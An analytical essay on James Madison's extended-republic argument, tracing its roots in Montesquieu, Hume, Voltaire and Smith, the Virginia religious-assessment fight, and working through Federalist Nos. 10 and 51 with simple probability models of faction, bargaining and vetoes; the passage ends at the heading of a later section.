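# Madison's extended-republic argument: whether many factions prevent tyranny, and what follows when there are few

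## Small republics, rival sects and the road to Madison's argument, 1733–1787

In his extended-republic argument, James Madison claimed that a large republic is less likely than a small one to oppress its own citizens, because it holds so many different groups that an oppressive majority will seldom form. Most educated people of his day believed that a large republic was more likely to become oppressive. Madison, a Virginia politician who later became the fourth president of the United States, published the argument in November 1787 in *Federalist* No. 10, one of a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to win support in New York for the new federal Constitution.

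It is unclear what protects everyone else if the powerful groups are few and their power does not come from the number of their supporters, a problem Madison touched on only in passing. A handful of companies or governments in control of advanced artificial intelligence would be one such case. How far Madison's reasoning applies depends on what he was arguing against and what he had seen, and both go back well before 1787.

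Madison used some ordinary words in special senses. By *faction* he meant a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the lasting interests of the whole community. Farmers who want better roads are not a faction, but farmers who want the legislature to cancel their debts may well be one, even if they make up most of the electorate. *Republic* in eighteenth-century usage covered most states in which the people, or some part of them, held supreme power; Madison narrowed it to government by elected representatives. An *extended republic* is such a government over a large population and territory with many different interests. *Majority tyranny* is the oppression of a minority by a majority acting through lawful government. The majority wins the election and passes the law, and the courts enforce it. This was awkward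 for republicans because their usual remedy for oppression was to give the people more say.

### Why a republic had to be small

The French jurist Montesquieu made the best-known case for small republics in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argued that a monarchy or a despotism can run on law and force, but a popular state also needs virtue, by which he meant love of the laws and of one's country, and a constant preference for the public interest over one's own. He thought this virtue was painful to keep up even in good conditions.

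Montesquieu argued that a large republic is harder to sustain than a small one, for two reasons. A large state produces large fortunes, and men who hold them lose their moderation and come to think they can find happiness and glory by oppressing their fellow citizens. The public good, which is plain and within every citizen's reach in a small republic, also gives way in a large one to "a thousand private views". Madison later accepted almost all of this description but drew the opposite conclusion, because a thousand private views are hard to combine into one oppressive majority.

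In *Myths Concerning Republicanism 5*, the historian Rachel Hammersley says the idea that republics had to be small was commonplace in the eighteenth century, and she names Jean-Jacques Rousseau as its other famous proponent besides Montesquieu. Opponents of the Constitution quoted Montesquieu against it in 1787.

Montesquieu argued that small republics are destroyed by foreign armies and large ones by an internal flaw. In the work's ninth book, *Concerning The Laws in The Relation They Have with Defensive Strength*, he proposed a confederate republic, a league of small republics that keep their own governments and fight as one. A usurper who grew too strong in one member state would alarm all the others, and the states still free could resist him with forces he did not control. This arrangement checks power within a large area, but it depends on each member state having its own government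 and troops, not on how many interests the citizens have.

### Hume's reply

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought the common opinion was false and explained why in "Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth" (1752), part of his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. Most of the essay is a plan for governing a country the size of Great Britain and Ireland, divided into 100 counties of 100 parishes each. The property holders of each parish elect one representative, 10,000 in all. Each county's hundred representatives then choose ten magistrates and one senator from among themselves. The hundred senators hold the executive power and debate every new law before the representatives decide on it. The representatives never all sit together. Each county's hundred meet in their own county, and a majority of counties decides.

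Hume deliberately divided his 10,000 representatives among many separate meetings. He agreed with Cardinal de Retz, a leader of a French rebellion a century earlier, that any large assembly behaves like a mob. One member has an absurd idea, he passes it to his neighbour, and soon the whole room shares it. If the same people meet in many separate rooms, the idea can't spread easily, and Hume expected good sense to win in most of them. He feared that a senate would split or that its members would combine, and he thought combination more dangerous. He wrote that the 10,000 representatives were too many to do either unless they met in one place and fell under ambitious leaders.

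He closed by applying the same reasoning to whole countries. He conceded that a large republic is harder to found than a small one, because people in distant provinces do not easily agree on a plan of free government but easily unite in revering a single man, who may use his popularity to make himself king. Neighbours in a city readily agree on a free constitution and can help one another defend it, but they live so close together that any surge of popular feeling spreads through the whole town. He therefore expected a large republic, once founded and given several tiers of election to refine the people's choices, to be steadier than a small one. Its parts are so far apart that nobody can easily hurry them "by intrigue, prejudice, or passion" into measures against the public interest.

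Hume's earlier essay *Of Parties in General* distinguished personal factions, based on friendship and enmity, from factions based on a real difference of interest, principle or attachment to a ruling family. He thought personal factions arise most easily in small republics, where every domestic quarrel becomes an affair of state, and gave as examples the feuding families and parties of Florence, Genoa and Rome. He also thought a lasting feud could start without any real difference, citing two parties in the Greek empire that formed around the colours of horse-racing teams and fought until they ruined the empire.

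Hume also saw that large numbers alone don't prevent oppression. Poland had more than 10,000 nobles, he noted, yet they oppressed the rest of the people, because power stayed in the same families and the nobles followed a few heads of families. His remark bears on every later attempt to judge a society's safety by counting its groups, because many people who follow a few leaders count, for this purpose, as a few.

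In the essay, Hume could not point to a large republic that had stayed free. He cited the Dutch United Provinces as proof that his scheme was practicable, but they were a small league of seven provinces, and he proposed to alter their constitution in several important respects.

### Counting sects

Hume's argument relies mostly on distance. Two other writers came closer to arguing from the number of groups, and both were counting religions.

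The French writer Voltaire spent about three years in England in the 1720s and published his impressions in 1733. In *On the Church of England*, he remarked that a single religion in the country would threaten tyranny and two would cut each other's throats, but that England had thirty, which lived happily together. His own description of England fits this theory poorly. By his reckoning, fewer than one person in twenty lived outside the established Church of England, and nobody could hold office without belonging to it. One sect therefore had an overwhelming majority, and something other than a balance among thirty must have restrained it. Voltaire mentions several things that could have done so. The sects had exhausted their fury in the civil wars of the previous century, and the ministry of the day would not let the Anglican clergy hold their assembly. On the London Exchange, a Jew, a Muslim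 and a Christian traded as though they shared a faith, and called only bankrupts infidels.

Adam Smith, the Scottish economist and a close friend of Hume, worked the idea out more fully. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that religious zeal is dangerous where a society tolerates only one sect, or where it is divided among two or three great sects and the teachers of each are "acting by concert" under regular discipline. Where there are two or three hundred sects, or a thousand, he thought the same zeal harmless, because no sect is large enough to disturb the public peace. Madison also used the word *concert* to describe people who share an aim finding one another and acting together.

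Smith gave two reasons for this. The first is that the preacher of a tiny sect has more adversaries than friends around him and has to learn moderation, while the preacher of a great established sect sees only followers and admirers. The second is that a small enough sect cannot do much harm, even if its preachers stay as fierce as ever. The second reason is stronger because it does not require anyone's character to improve.

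Smith made his argument conditional on a government that was "perfectly decided" to let every sect alone and to make every sect let the others alone. Under such a government, he thought, the sects would keep subdividing on their own until they were numerous enough. A republic cannot take an impartial government for granted, because the members of the sects elect it, and a majority of them might elect one that is far from impartial.

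Voltaire and Smith both treat a small number of large rivals as the worst case or close to it, presumably because each rival is big enough to hope for victory and organised enough to try for it. Voltaire says that going from one religion to two replaces tyranny with slaughter, and Smith gives the same warning about a single sect as about two or three great ones. So neither believed that danger falls steadily as the number of groups rises. Voltaire skips from two religions to thirty, and Smith from three sects to a couple of hundred, so neither says how safe people are among five or ten great sects. They also offer little evidence for the cases they do describe.

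### What Madison saw in the states

Madison grew up in a colony whose established church used the law against its rivals. As a young man, he complained in a letter to a friend that five or six well-meaning men were in jail in a neighbouring county for publishing their religious opinions. The Founders' Constitution reprints the letter under *Amendment I (Religion)*.

Virginia disestablished the Anglican church in 1779, and its legislators then had to decide whether and how the state would support religion. One option was a general assessment, which the Library of Congress describes as a tax on every citizen to support religion, with each choosing the church that would receive his share. Legislators turned to these assessments because the public would no longer accept state support for only one denomination. Such laws took effect in Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Hampshire, while Maryland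 and Georgia passed them but did not put them into practice. In November 1784, according to the history site Don't Know Much, Virginia's House of Delegates adopted a resolution for an assessment to benefit all Christian sects, including those that had dissented from the Church of England. American Heritage's *1785 Two Hundred Years Ago* quotes the bill's promise of a "moderate" annual tax and reports that its backers said they wanted to halt moral decay.

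A tax for one church would have given every other church a reason to resist, but the bill's tax would have paid all of them, so each had a reason to support it. Virginia's variety of sects was therefore no great obstacle to a majority in favour. Madison saw the danger in much the same way. In August 1785 he wrote to Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in France, that only a coalition of sects could endanger religious rights. By this reasoning, citizens were safe only as long as the sects had no shared interest to unite them.

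Madison wrote an anonymous petition against the tax, the *Memorial and Remonstrance*, in June 1785, after the bill had passed a second reading. The constitutional historian Leonard Levy (1986), in *Madison's "Memorial and Remonstrance" (1785)*, credits the petition with turning public opinion over the summer and bringing in legislators who opposed the bill. The scholarly chapter *The Meaning of Religious Liberty in Virginia* attributes the defeat to petitions from dissenters as well as to Madison, so American Heritage can hardly be right that he stood alone against the bill's many backers. The bill failed, and in January 1786 the legislature enacted Jefferson's statute for religious freedom instead. The Library of Congress calls the alliance that then separated church and state incongruous because it joined Baptists to theological liberals.

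The episode only partly fits the extended-republic argument. Having many sects did not prevent a majority from forming in favor of the tax. Opponents broke that majority afterwards, but to do so, people who agreed on little else had to find one another, petition together and win an election. Whatever makes it hard for an oppressive majority to combine will usually make that kind of resistance harder too.

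Madison took his other examples from debt. After the Revolutionary War many Americans owed money they could not easily repay. State legislatures helped them by issuing paper money, letting them pay by instalments, closing the courts to creditors, and making property legal tender, which meant that creditors had to accept it as payment. When paper notes lose value but the law obliges creditors to accept them at face value, debtors repay less than they borrowed and creditors bear the loss. Rhode Island went furthest, issuing paper money in 1786 and penalizing anyone who refused it. Madison saw in these laws a majority using lawful votes to take a minority's property, though debtors could fairly answer that coin was scarce and that they stood to lose their farms.

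By October 1786 Madison had turned the complaint into a general point. In a letter to his fellow Virginian James Monroe about the northern states' readiness to let Spain control the Mississippi in exchange for access to Spanish ports, he criticized the maxim that the interest of the majority is the standard of right and wrong. Aaron Zubia (2026) points out in *Beyond Hume* that Madison accepted the maxim if "interest" meant ultimate happiness, with every moral ingredient included, but he thought that if it meant immediate gain, the maxim allowed a majority to despoil everyone else.

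### "Vices of the Political System"

Madison first set out the argument in April 1787 in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, a working memorandum he wrote a few weeks before the Constitutional Convention met in Philadelphia. He listed twelve faults, some in the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that bound the thirteen states together, and some in the states themselves. The eleventh, the injustice of state laws, alarmed him more than the states' bad drafting or constant changes of mind, because it put in doubt the principle that the majority is the safest guardian of the public good and of private rights.

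Madison blamed the politicians first. He thought men sought office from ambition or personal interest more often than from public spirit, and were good at presenting selfish measures as public ones. But he considered the people themselves a worse cause. Every civilised society, he argued, is divided into creditors and debtors, rich and poor, farmers, merchants and manufacturers, as well as rival sects, districts and followers of different political leaders. Since the majority in a republic ultimately makes the law, whatever groups it consists of, he asked what would restrain a majority that shared an interest in doing wrong.

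Madison considered three motives that might restrain a majority from injustice, and he trusted none of them. The first was prudence, since honesty is the best policy in the long run, but nations forget this as easily as individuals do. The second was concern for reputation. It weakens in a crowd, where each person bears only a small share of the blame, and it depends on public opinion, which within a society is the opinion of the majority. In his example, no ordinary citizen or assemblyman in Rhode Island had ever cared how paper money would look to people in France or Holland, or even in Massachusetts and Connecticut. It was enough for the citizen that the measure served his interest and for the assemblyman that it was popular. The third was religion, but Madison observed that members of assemblies will join, under oath, in acts their consciences would reject if proposed to them in private.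 Religion could also become a motive for oppression.

He then imagined three people, the interest of each depending on the votes of the others. If two of them had an interest opposed to the rights of the third, no prudent person would want to be the third. Madison thought two thousand people would be no less likely to encroach on the rights of one thousand, and cited the factions of chartered towns and little republics as evidence. The comparison shows that a larger population does not by itself protect a minority, which is in as much danger when three thousand people split two to one as when three do.

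If a larger society is safer, then, the reason must lie in how its people divide. Madison argued that fewer people in a large society are likely to share any one interest or passion, because the society "becomes broken into a greater variety of interests", which check each other. People who do share one also have "less opportunity of communication and concert". He was explicit that size does not improve people's motives, since a majority that does feel a common interest will be as strongly tempted in a large republic as in a small one. He inferred that the smaller the state, the greater the troubles of popular government, which is the reverse of Montesquieu's thesis. *Federalist* No. 10 gave the full reasoning seven months later.

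Madison's argument for a large republic was an inference, and he called it one. All his evidence came from small places that had gone wrong, so it showed that at least some small republics were dangerous, but not that large ones were safe. He had no test case in 1787, and neither had Hume in 1752.

Historians have long argued over how much of this Madison owed to Hume. Adéla Rádková (2021) traces the Humean reading to the 1940s and the doctoral dissertation of the American historian Douglass Adair, and notes that it later met very influential criticism. *That Politics May Be Reduced to a Science* (Adair, 1957) made the case famous. Adair found in *Federalist* No. 10 a word borrowed from Hume, a sentence taken over almost whole, and an "exactly parallel march of ideas", in phrases quoted with approval by The Federalist (2019), a modern opinion magazine unrelated to Madison's essays. He also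 imagined Madison writing with Hume's *Essays* open on the table.

Zubia calls that picture unfounded. He accepts that Madison read Hume, who was on the extracurricular reading list of John Witherspoon, Madison's teacher at Princeton, and that Madison seems to have learned something from him about the uses of faction. But he disputes the importance that scholars since Adair have given to Hume's influence. On his reading, Madison always treated the clash of interests as a secondary device and put his main hope in reason, conscience and disinterested representatives. As evidence he cites a later essay in which Madison mocked the idea of creating new parties to check the old ones, comparing it to promoting new vices to counteract existing ones. A guest on the National Constitution Center's *We The People*, who has written a book on the friendship between Hume and Smith, names both men as Madison's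 main sources.

The texts suggest that only part of Madison's argument came from Hume. Hume's closing paragraph makes the point about distance, and Madison's remark on communication and concert could easily come from it. The variety of interests is at least as important in "Vices", but it is hard to find in Hume's essay. Hume mentions a "separation of places and interests" once, as a precaution against collusion among his magistrates. On variety, Madison is closer to Smith's discussion of sects, and he may have learned the point from the assessment fight rather than from a book.

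Madison did not yet expect size alone to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another. He wrote in the memorandum that the great need was a sovereign power neutral enough to prevent this, but controlled enough not to pursue an interest of its own against the whole. He thought an absolute monarch was neutral among his subjects but sacrificed them to his ambition or avarice, while the government of a small republic could not easily betray the whole society but took sides within it. He expected an extensive republic to temper the faults of a small one, but he also wanted elections designed to bring forward the best people and a national veto over state laws. In a letter to George Washington that same April, he hoped the veto would serve as a "disinterested & dispassionate" umpire. The convention left it out of the Constitution.

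The memorandum's sixth heading, on the lack of any federal guarantee against violence within the states, also bears on the whole argument, though Madison did not connect the two. He observed that republican theory treats right and power as the same thing because it places both in the majority, but that experience suggested otherwise. A minority that included both the people with military skill and those with great wealth might conquer the rest, even if it was only a third of the whole. A third of the voters might also prevail by recruiting men too poor to have the vote. He added that the theory was even more mistaken where slavery existed. Five headings later he wrote as though the majority always makes the law and the only problem is to restrain it. A large and varied republic may make such a majority hard to assemble, but this does not restrain a minority that can get its way without one.

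## The argument of Federalist No. 10, step by step

Madison published *The Federalist 10* in the New York *Daily Advertiser* on 22 November 1787. He argued largely by elimination, listing the possible cures for faction, rejecting them one at a time and defending the one that was left.

1. There are two ways to cure faction: remove its causes or control its effects.
2. A government could remove the causes by abolishing liberty, or by giving all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests. Abolishing liberty would be worse than faction, and nobody can make free people think and want alike.
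3. Factions will therefore keep forming, and the only hope is to control what they do.
4. A faction smaller than a majority loses, because the majority can vote it down.
5. A majority faction wins the vote, so voting is no protection against it. Two things can still stop it. Either most citizens never share the oppressive motive at the same time, or those who share it cannot act together.
6. Conscience and religion will not hold back a majority that has both the motive and the opportunity.
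7. A larger society contains more interests, so a majority of it is less likely to share a motive for oppression.
8. If a majority does share one, its members are more numerous and further apart. They find it harder to discover how strong they are and to act in unison.
9. A large republic is therefore safer from majority faction than a small one, and the Union is safer than any of its states.

The conclusion follows if the steps are true, but Madison defended some of them at length and others hardly at all.

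### Why factions keep forming

Madison spent longest on the claim that free people will always divide. People reason badly, and self-love biases their conclusions. They also differ in their ability to acquire property. Because a free government protects those abilities, people end up with different amounts and kinds of property, which shape what they want from the law. Religion, theories of government and attachment to rival leaders divide people further. He thought even frivolous distinctions would set people against each other when they had nothing substantial to quarrel about. But he called the unequal distribution of property the most common and durable source of faction.

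Madison had used the same point against the defenders of small republics a month before the essay appeared, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of 24 October 1787. He wrote that they reasoned as if all citizens had exactly the same interests and feelings. If that were true, a majority could never wrong a minority, since the two would want the same things, and a small state would be the best place to collect everyone's opinion. But he knew of no civilised society whose citizens were nearly so alike.

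Interests become dangerous in a legislature because legislators decide cases in which they are parties, though no court lets a man judge his own cause. Madison observed that a law on private debts is in effect a judgment between creditors and debtors, and that the larger side decides it. He thought taxes were the worst case, because the majority saves every extra shilling it makes the minority pay. Wise statesmen might adjust these claims fairly, but they will not always be in office. Even when they are, he expected the immediate gain that one side can make by ignoring the other to outweigh distant considerations.

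### Minority factions

Madison dealt with minority factions in two sentences. He wrote that such a faction may clog the administration and convulse society, but it cannot carry out its violence under the forms of the Constitution because the majority will defeat it by regular vote. He called this protection the republican principle.

That claim covers only oppression by law, not a minority taking power by force, although Madison had warned in April that a third of the people might do so. It also assumes that the majority notices what the minority wants and votes against it. Since the late 1950s, economists have argued that a small organised group often gets its law passed because most voters do neither. Madison may have thought this step too obvious to need evidence. He offered none, and all his recent examples were of majorities behaving badly.

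### Majority factions: motive and concert

Against a majority, Madison relied on two separate obstacles. One concerns what people want and the other concerns what they can do about it.

Variety makes a majority less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. A small society has few distinct interests, so one of them will often include most of the citizens. If the society grows by taking in places with different crops, trades and churches, an interest that held a majority in one place becomes a minority in the whole. Madison expected a craze for paper money or for cancelling debts to spread through a whole state less often than a single county, and through the whole Union less often than a single state. A larger population alone would not have this effect, as he had shown in April by comparing three people with three thousand.

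Large numbers and long distances make it hard for citizens to act together. Those who would like to seize their neighbours' property may not know how many others feel the same, and they cannot easily agree on a plan with strangers several hundred miles away. Hume had already argued that distance slows a popular passion. Madison added that when people know their purpose is dishonest, distrust checks their communication "in proportion to the number whose concurrence is necessary".

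Distrust could grow quickly with numbers because each conspirator has more people to fear. As an illustration that is not Madison's, suppose that each party to a dishonest plan keeps faith with probability 0.9, however many parties there are, and that one betrayal ruins the plan. The plan then survives with probability 0.73 among three parties, 0.35 among ten, and 0.06 among twenty-six.

This check works only on people who think they are doing wrong. Rhode Island's debtors, who believed they were losing their farms because coin was scarce, had no reason to hide their plans. Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, questions how far a guilty conscience could restrain factions as ruthless as the ones Madison describes. He puts more weight on the ordinary suspicion between unlike groups, which would distrust one another whether or not they thought the plan unjust. That seems right,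 but ordinary suspicion also hinders honest coalitions.

It is therefore unclear why a large republic would stop bad majorities but not good ones, since a majority for building lighthouses also has to find its members, agree on terms and trust strangers. Carey raises this objection and answers on Madison's behalf that, in a large and varied country, most disputes directly concern only a few groups. That leaves enough representatives with nothing to gain to act as a kind of jury between the contending sides. On this account, a proposal that harms nobody's rights has a fair chance of persuading them, but a plan to rob one group for another's benefit does not.

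Carey concludes that Madison's scheme needs a government that does fairly little. Once a legislature hands out benefits and burdens to nearly everyone, almost nobody is disinterested, and groups begin to trade votes instead of judging one another's claims. The conclusion suits Carey's politics, since he was a critic of the New Deal, but the mechanism is plausible whatever one thinks of the programmes he disliked. His argument has weaker support in Madison's text. Madison did want a government that was neutral between the parts of society, but in No. 10 he described legislators as advocates for their own causes, and he never mentioned the disinterested among them acting as a jury.

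### Whether large districts elect better representatives

No. 10 contains a second argument for a large republic, about the quality of representatives. Madison hoped that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views", because they might see the country's true interest better than the voters. He admitted that men of "factious tempers" might instead win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people. He gave two reasons to expect the better outcome more often in a large republic.

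The first reason is that a large republic has more fit candidates for each seat. Any assembly needs enough members to prevent a few from conspiring, but few enough to avoid the confusion of a crowd. A large republic therefore has fewer representatives per citizen than a small one. Suppose that one citizen in a hundred is fit for office. A republic of 10,000 citizens with fifty seats has a hundred fit citizens, or two for each seat. A republic of a million with two hundred seats has 10,000, or fifty for each seat. The second reason is that a large electorate is harder to bribe or deceive than a small one, so votes will tend to go to people with established reputations.

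Carey accepts that a larger republic has more talent to choose from, but points out that Madison does not show that voters will choose the talented candidates. His example is a school of 5,000 pupils, which can field a better football team than a school of 500, though its coach may still pick the worst players. Madison also thought that a representative with too many voters in his district knows little of local circumstances, while one with too few is too attached to them. He thought the Constitution struck a good balance by leaving local matters to the states.

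The rest of Madison's argument does not depend on large districts choosing better representatives than small ones. Even if they chose no better, a majority in a large republic would still be less likely to share a motive for oppression, and one that did would find it harder to act together. Madison wrote that factious combinations were less dangerous in a republic than in a direct democracy "principally" because a republic could include more citizens and territory.

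### A numerical example

Madison's claim about variety is about probability, though he gave no numbers. A simple model makes its assumptions easier to see. Suppose a society consists of groups of equal size, and each wants some oppressive measure with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The measure passes if more than half of the groups want it.

With three groups, the measure passes if exactly two want it or if all three do. The first has probability 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189, and the second 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, for a total of 0.216. The same calculation gives 0.163 for five groups, 0.078 for eleven and about 0.0014 for fifty-one. The danger falls from more than one chance in five to about one in seven hundred, even though each group is as likely as before to want the measure. This happens because 30 per cent of the groups want the measure on average, and the actual share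 is much less likely to rise above half by chance when there are more groups.

In 1785, two years before Federalist No. 10, the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, if every voter is independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Madison's case is the same theorem with groups in place of voters. If each group is more likely than not to reject the oppressive measure, a majority is more likely to reject it the more groups there are.

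It is doubtful that Madison knew the theorem. Jefferson sent him a copy of Condorcet's book to pass on to Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia. *Thomas Jefferson, James Madison, probability and constitutions* (McLean 2009) reports that Madison kept it for only nine days. McLean thinks that was too short a time to absorb a difficult work meant for someone else, and traces Madison's strategic reasoning to Hume instead. The ALI Adviser's *The Real Preference of Voters*, the abstract of a legal paper, cites a letter from late in Madison's life as evidence that he understood and accepted Condorcet's mathematics of majority rule. Both may be right, since a letter from his old age is poor evidence of what he knew in 1787.

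The theorem also counts against Madison's argument when each group is more likely than not to want an oppressive measure. If that probability is 0.6, adding groups raises the chance of oppression from 0.648 with three groups to about 0.93 with fifty-one. At exactly 0.5, the number of groups makes no difference. So a large republic protects people only against measures that most groups would probably reject. A scheme to enrich tobacco planters at the expense of merchants, fishermen and wheat farmers may well be such a measure, but the persecution of a small minority whom nearly everyone dislikes is not, nor is a tax that most groups expect to profit from. In those cases the minority might be safer in a small state where opinion happened to differ.

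Whether the groups' wishes are independent matters as much as the probability itself. Suppose one year in four brings a slump. Each group wants to cancel debts with probability 0.6 in a slump year and 0.2 in any other year. Each group still wants the measure 30 per cent of the time overall, but now the groups tend to want it in the same years. The last column of the table gives the chance of a majority for it in a year picked at random.

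| Number of equal groups | Each wants it with probability 0.3, independently | Each wants it with probability 0.6, independently | Average of 0.3, with slumps that move every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.648 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.683 | 0.214 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.753 | 0.197 |
| 51 | 0.0014 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

When slumps can occur, fifty-one groups are about as dangerous as three, and slightly more dangerous than eleven. Adding more groups would bring the risk towards 0.25, the chance of a slump. If a common cause completely determined every group's wishes, the risk would stay at 0.3 for any number of groups.

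Common causes are easy to overlook because they can affect people who never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes are not necessarily statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Voters who share evidence, concepts or circumstances will tend to be right or wrong together, and so will groups that read the same newspapers or owe money to the same banks. Madison's expectation that a rage for paper money would stay local assumed that its causes were local too. That was reasonable in 1787, when news travelled by horse and ship, but there was some evidence against it. Several states had passed debtor relief in the same years because the war had left people in debt all over the country.

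The number of groups is also a poor guide to the risk when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose one group has 40 per cent of the votes, sixty small groups have 1 per cent each, and each group independently wants the measure with probability 0.3. When the large group wants the measure, it needs the support of eleven small groups, and on average eighteen will agree. The measure therefore almost always passes when the large group wants it and almost never otherwise. The risk is about 0.3, the same as if the country had only one group, so a faction well short of a majority can cancel nearly all the benefit of variety.

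The model leaves out bargaining, though groups that want different things can trade. *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II*, an essay in the online magazine Law & Liberty, illustrates this with a tax. If a legislature contains only a majority faction and a minority faction, the majority can put most of the tax on the minority, which cannot stop it. With three equal factions, any two can agree to pay a sixth each and leave the remaining faction to pay two-thirds. But the loser can offer one of the winners a better deal and form a new majority against the other winner. A counter-offer can undo any unfair division, so oppression is harder to sustain with three factions than with two.

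This benefit differs from the one in the model. Groups can still exploit one another at any given moment, but the same group is unlikely to lose every time. Even that depends on other groups being willing to accept the loser as a coalition partner. Law & Liberty, discussing minorities with no ordinary opportunity to join a coalition, gives the race laws of Georgia around 1930 as an example of unjust laws that were all too stable. Constant change also does harm. Madison complained in another *Federalist* essay that no prudent merchant would risk his fortune under laws that might change before he could finish his venture.

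### Why a republic can be too large

No. 10 reads as though a larger republic were always better at controlling factions. The only upper limit it sets is on the size of electoral districts. But in a letter to Jefferson the month before, Madison had written that the doctrine "can only hold within a sphere of a mean extent", meaning a territory of middling size. If the republic is too small, oppressive groups combine too easily against the weaker party. If it is too large, citizens may find "a defensive concert" against oppressive officials too difficult.

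Defensive concert, in which citizens combine to resist their rulers, runs into the same difficulties as an oppressive majority, as the fight over Virginia's church tax suggested. The size and distance that stop bad majorities may therefore also stop the people from acting when their rulers turn on them.

The two obstacles to oppression do not hinder resistance equally. If rulers oppress everybody, then everybody has a motive to resist, however varied their interests. The variety that makes a common motive for oppression rare therefore does little to hinder resistance in that case. Difficulty of communication hinders both oppression and resistance. A republic protected mainly by its variety would therefore be better able to resist its rulers than one protected mainly by distance. Rulers may know this too, and may favour some groups at the expense of others so that no general motive for resistance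 arises. Madison knew he was borrowing a tyrant's method. He wrote in the letter that *divide et impera*, or divide and rule, was, "under certain qualifications", the only policy that could govern a republic justly.

The letter gives no figure for the right size and no way of finding one. In this passage Madison was mainly defending the national veto over state laws, which the convention had rejected by a bare majority. Jefferson might well ask why private rights would be safer with a national government than with the states, since both answered to majorities. Madison replied with the argument from variety. He then argued that, in a country the size of the United States, the general government would be removed enough from the parties in each state to be impartial between them, while its dependence on the community would keep it from acting against the interests of the whole.

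Madison did not repeat in No. 10 his warning that citizens of too large a republic might find it hard to unite against oppressive rulers. He may have left it out because the essay was meant to win votes for ratification, and opponents of the Constitution were already saying that a distant government would escape the people's control. In February 1788, he wrote that a larger society is more capable of governing itself "provided it lie within a practicable sphere", and that a federal system could make this sphere very large.

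### Two kinds of check in Federalist No. 51

*The Federalist 51* appeared in the New York *Independent Journal* on 6 February 1788. Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but the internal evidence points to Madison. Most of it deals with a separate danger, that one branch of government will absorb the powers of the others. Madison did not trust written limits to prevent this. He wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others and its members to have a personal reason for doing so, an idea he expressed in the essay's best-known line, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a president whose standing depends on the powers of his office will defend those powers even if he cares little for the Constitution.

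Under that design, members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another or setting their pay. Since the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, it should consist of two houses chosen in different ways. The executive is weaker and needs a veto, but Madison doubted that an absolute veto was wise, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The people also divide power between the states and the national government, so that each can check the other.

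This is a check by veto, in which a few bodies each have the power and the motive to block the others, and a measure fails if any one of them refuses. The protection described in No. 10 is a check by numbers, in which no group has a veto but there are too many groups for a majority of them to combine. Madison restated it near the end of No. 51, where he wrote that many interests protect civil rights as many sects protect religious rights, and that the degree of security depends on their number. He even said that oppressive combinations become easier "in exact proportion" as the Union breaks up into smaller confederacies. The relationship in the model is not proportional, since going from three groups to five reduces the risk by about a quarter, while going from eleven to fifty-one reduces it more than fiftyfold.

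The same model shows how a check by veto differs from a check by numbers. Suppose three bodies each favour an oppressive measure independently with probability 0.3. The risk that it passes is 0.216 if any two of them can pass it, but only 0.027 if all three must agree. A check by numbers would need about twenty-one equal groups to bring the risk that low. In the example with slumps, the risk is 0.06 with three vetoes and 0.24 under majority rule. A check by veto can therefore work with very few parties, and it protects better than majority rule when a common cause affects them all.

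A veto can stop good measures as well as bad ones. Suppose that each of the three bodies independently supports a just law with probability 0.7. The law would pass 78 per cent of the time by majority vote, but only 34 per cent of the time if each body had a veto. Vetoes also protect existing unjust laws, since any body that benefits from one can block its repeal. A society can have many groups without anyone planning it, but someone has to create vetoes, and a body keeps its veto only as long as the others accept its refusal as binding.

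Madison's branches of government depended partly on the groups in society. If one faction filled both houses and the presidency, nobody in office would want to use the veto against it. *James Madison and the Logic of Republican Government* therefore treats the separation of powers in No. 51 as depending on the variety of interests in No. 10. Choosing each branch in a different way makes it less likely that one faction will fill them all, but does not rule it out. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and the rest auxiliary precautions.

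Madison considered one other way to protect a minority, which was to set up "a will in the community independent of the majority", such as a hereditary king. He rejected it as precarious because a ruler who does not depend on society may side with an unjust majority as easily as with its victims, or turn against both. For this reason, he insisted that all authority in the United States would derive from the society, even though it contained factions.

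No. 51 also has a brief argument about strong factions that relies on neither kind of check. In a state of nature, Madison wrote, even strong individuals accept a government that protects the weak, because they are unsure of remaining strong. For the same reason, the more powerful factions in a lawless republic will gradually come to want a government that protects everyone. He thought that if Rhode Island left the Union, its own factions would soon call for a power independent of the people. But the argument gives a faction no reason to accept restraint if it is sure of staying strong. The remedy was also a bad one by Madison's own account, since the factions would be asking for the kind of independent ruler he considered a precarious safeguard.

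### The five conditions

No. 10, read with the letter and No. 51, suggests that Madison's argument depends on five conditions, though he never listed them.

1. Power follows votes. A faction gets its way only if enough citizens support it. Without this, Madison could not dismiss minority factions in two sentences, because losing an election does not stop a group whose power comes from wealth, arms or control of something that others need.

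2. Groups are many, and none is near a majority. If there are only three, chance or a single bargain can produce an oppressive majority. If one has 40 per cent of the votes, dozens of small rivals offer little protection against it.

3. Their motives are independent. Each group must have its own reasons for wanting or opposing a measure, and most must be more likely to oppose an oppressive one than to want it. A shared slump, fear or hatred can make fifty groups behave like one.

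4. Combining is costly. People who share an oppressive aim must find it hard to discover one another, communicate, agree and trust. The cost must not be so high that citizens cannot combine against their rulers, and Madison gave no way to tell where that point lies.

5. The government is not itself a faction. Those in office must be neutral enough between groups to protect each from the others, and must not have an interest of their own opposed to everyone else's. Madison relied on elections for much of this, so officials who could keep power without votes would escape his main safeguard against them.

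## Objections, parties and slavery, 1787–1861

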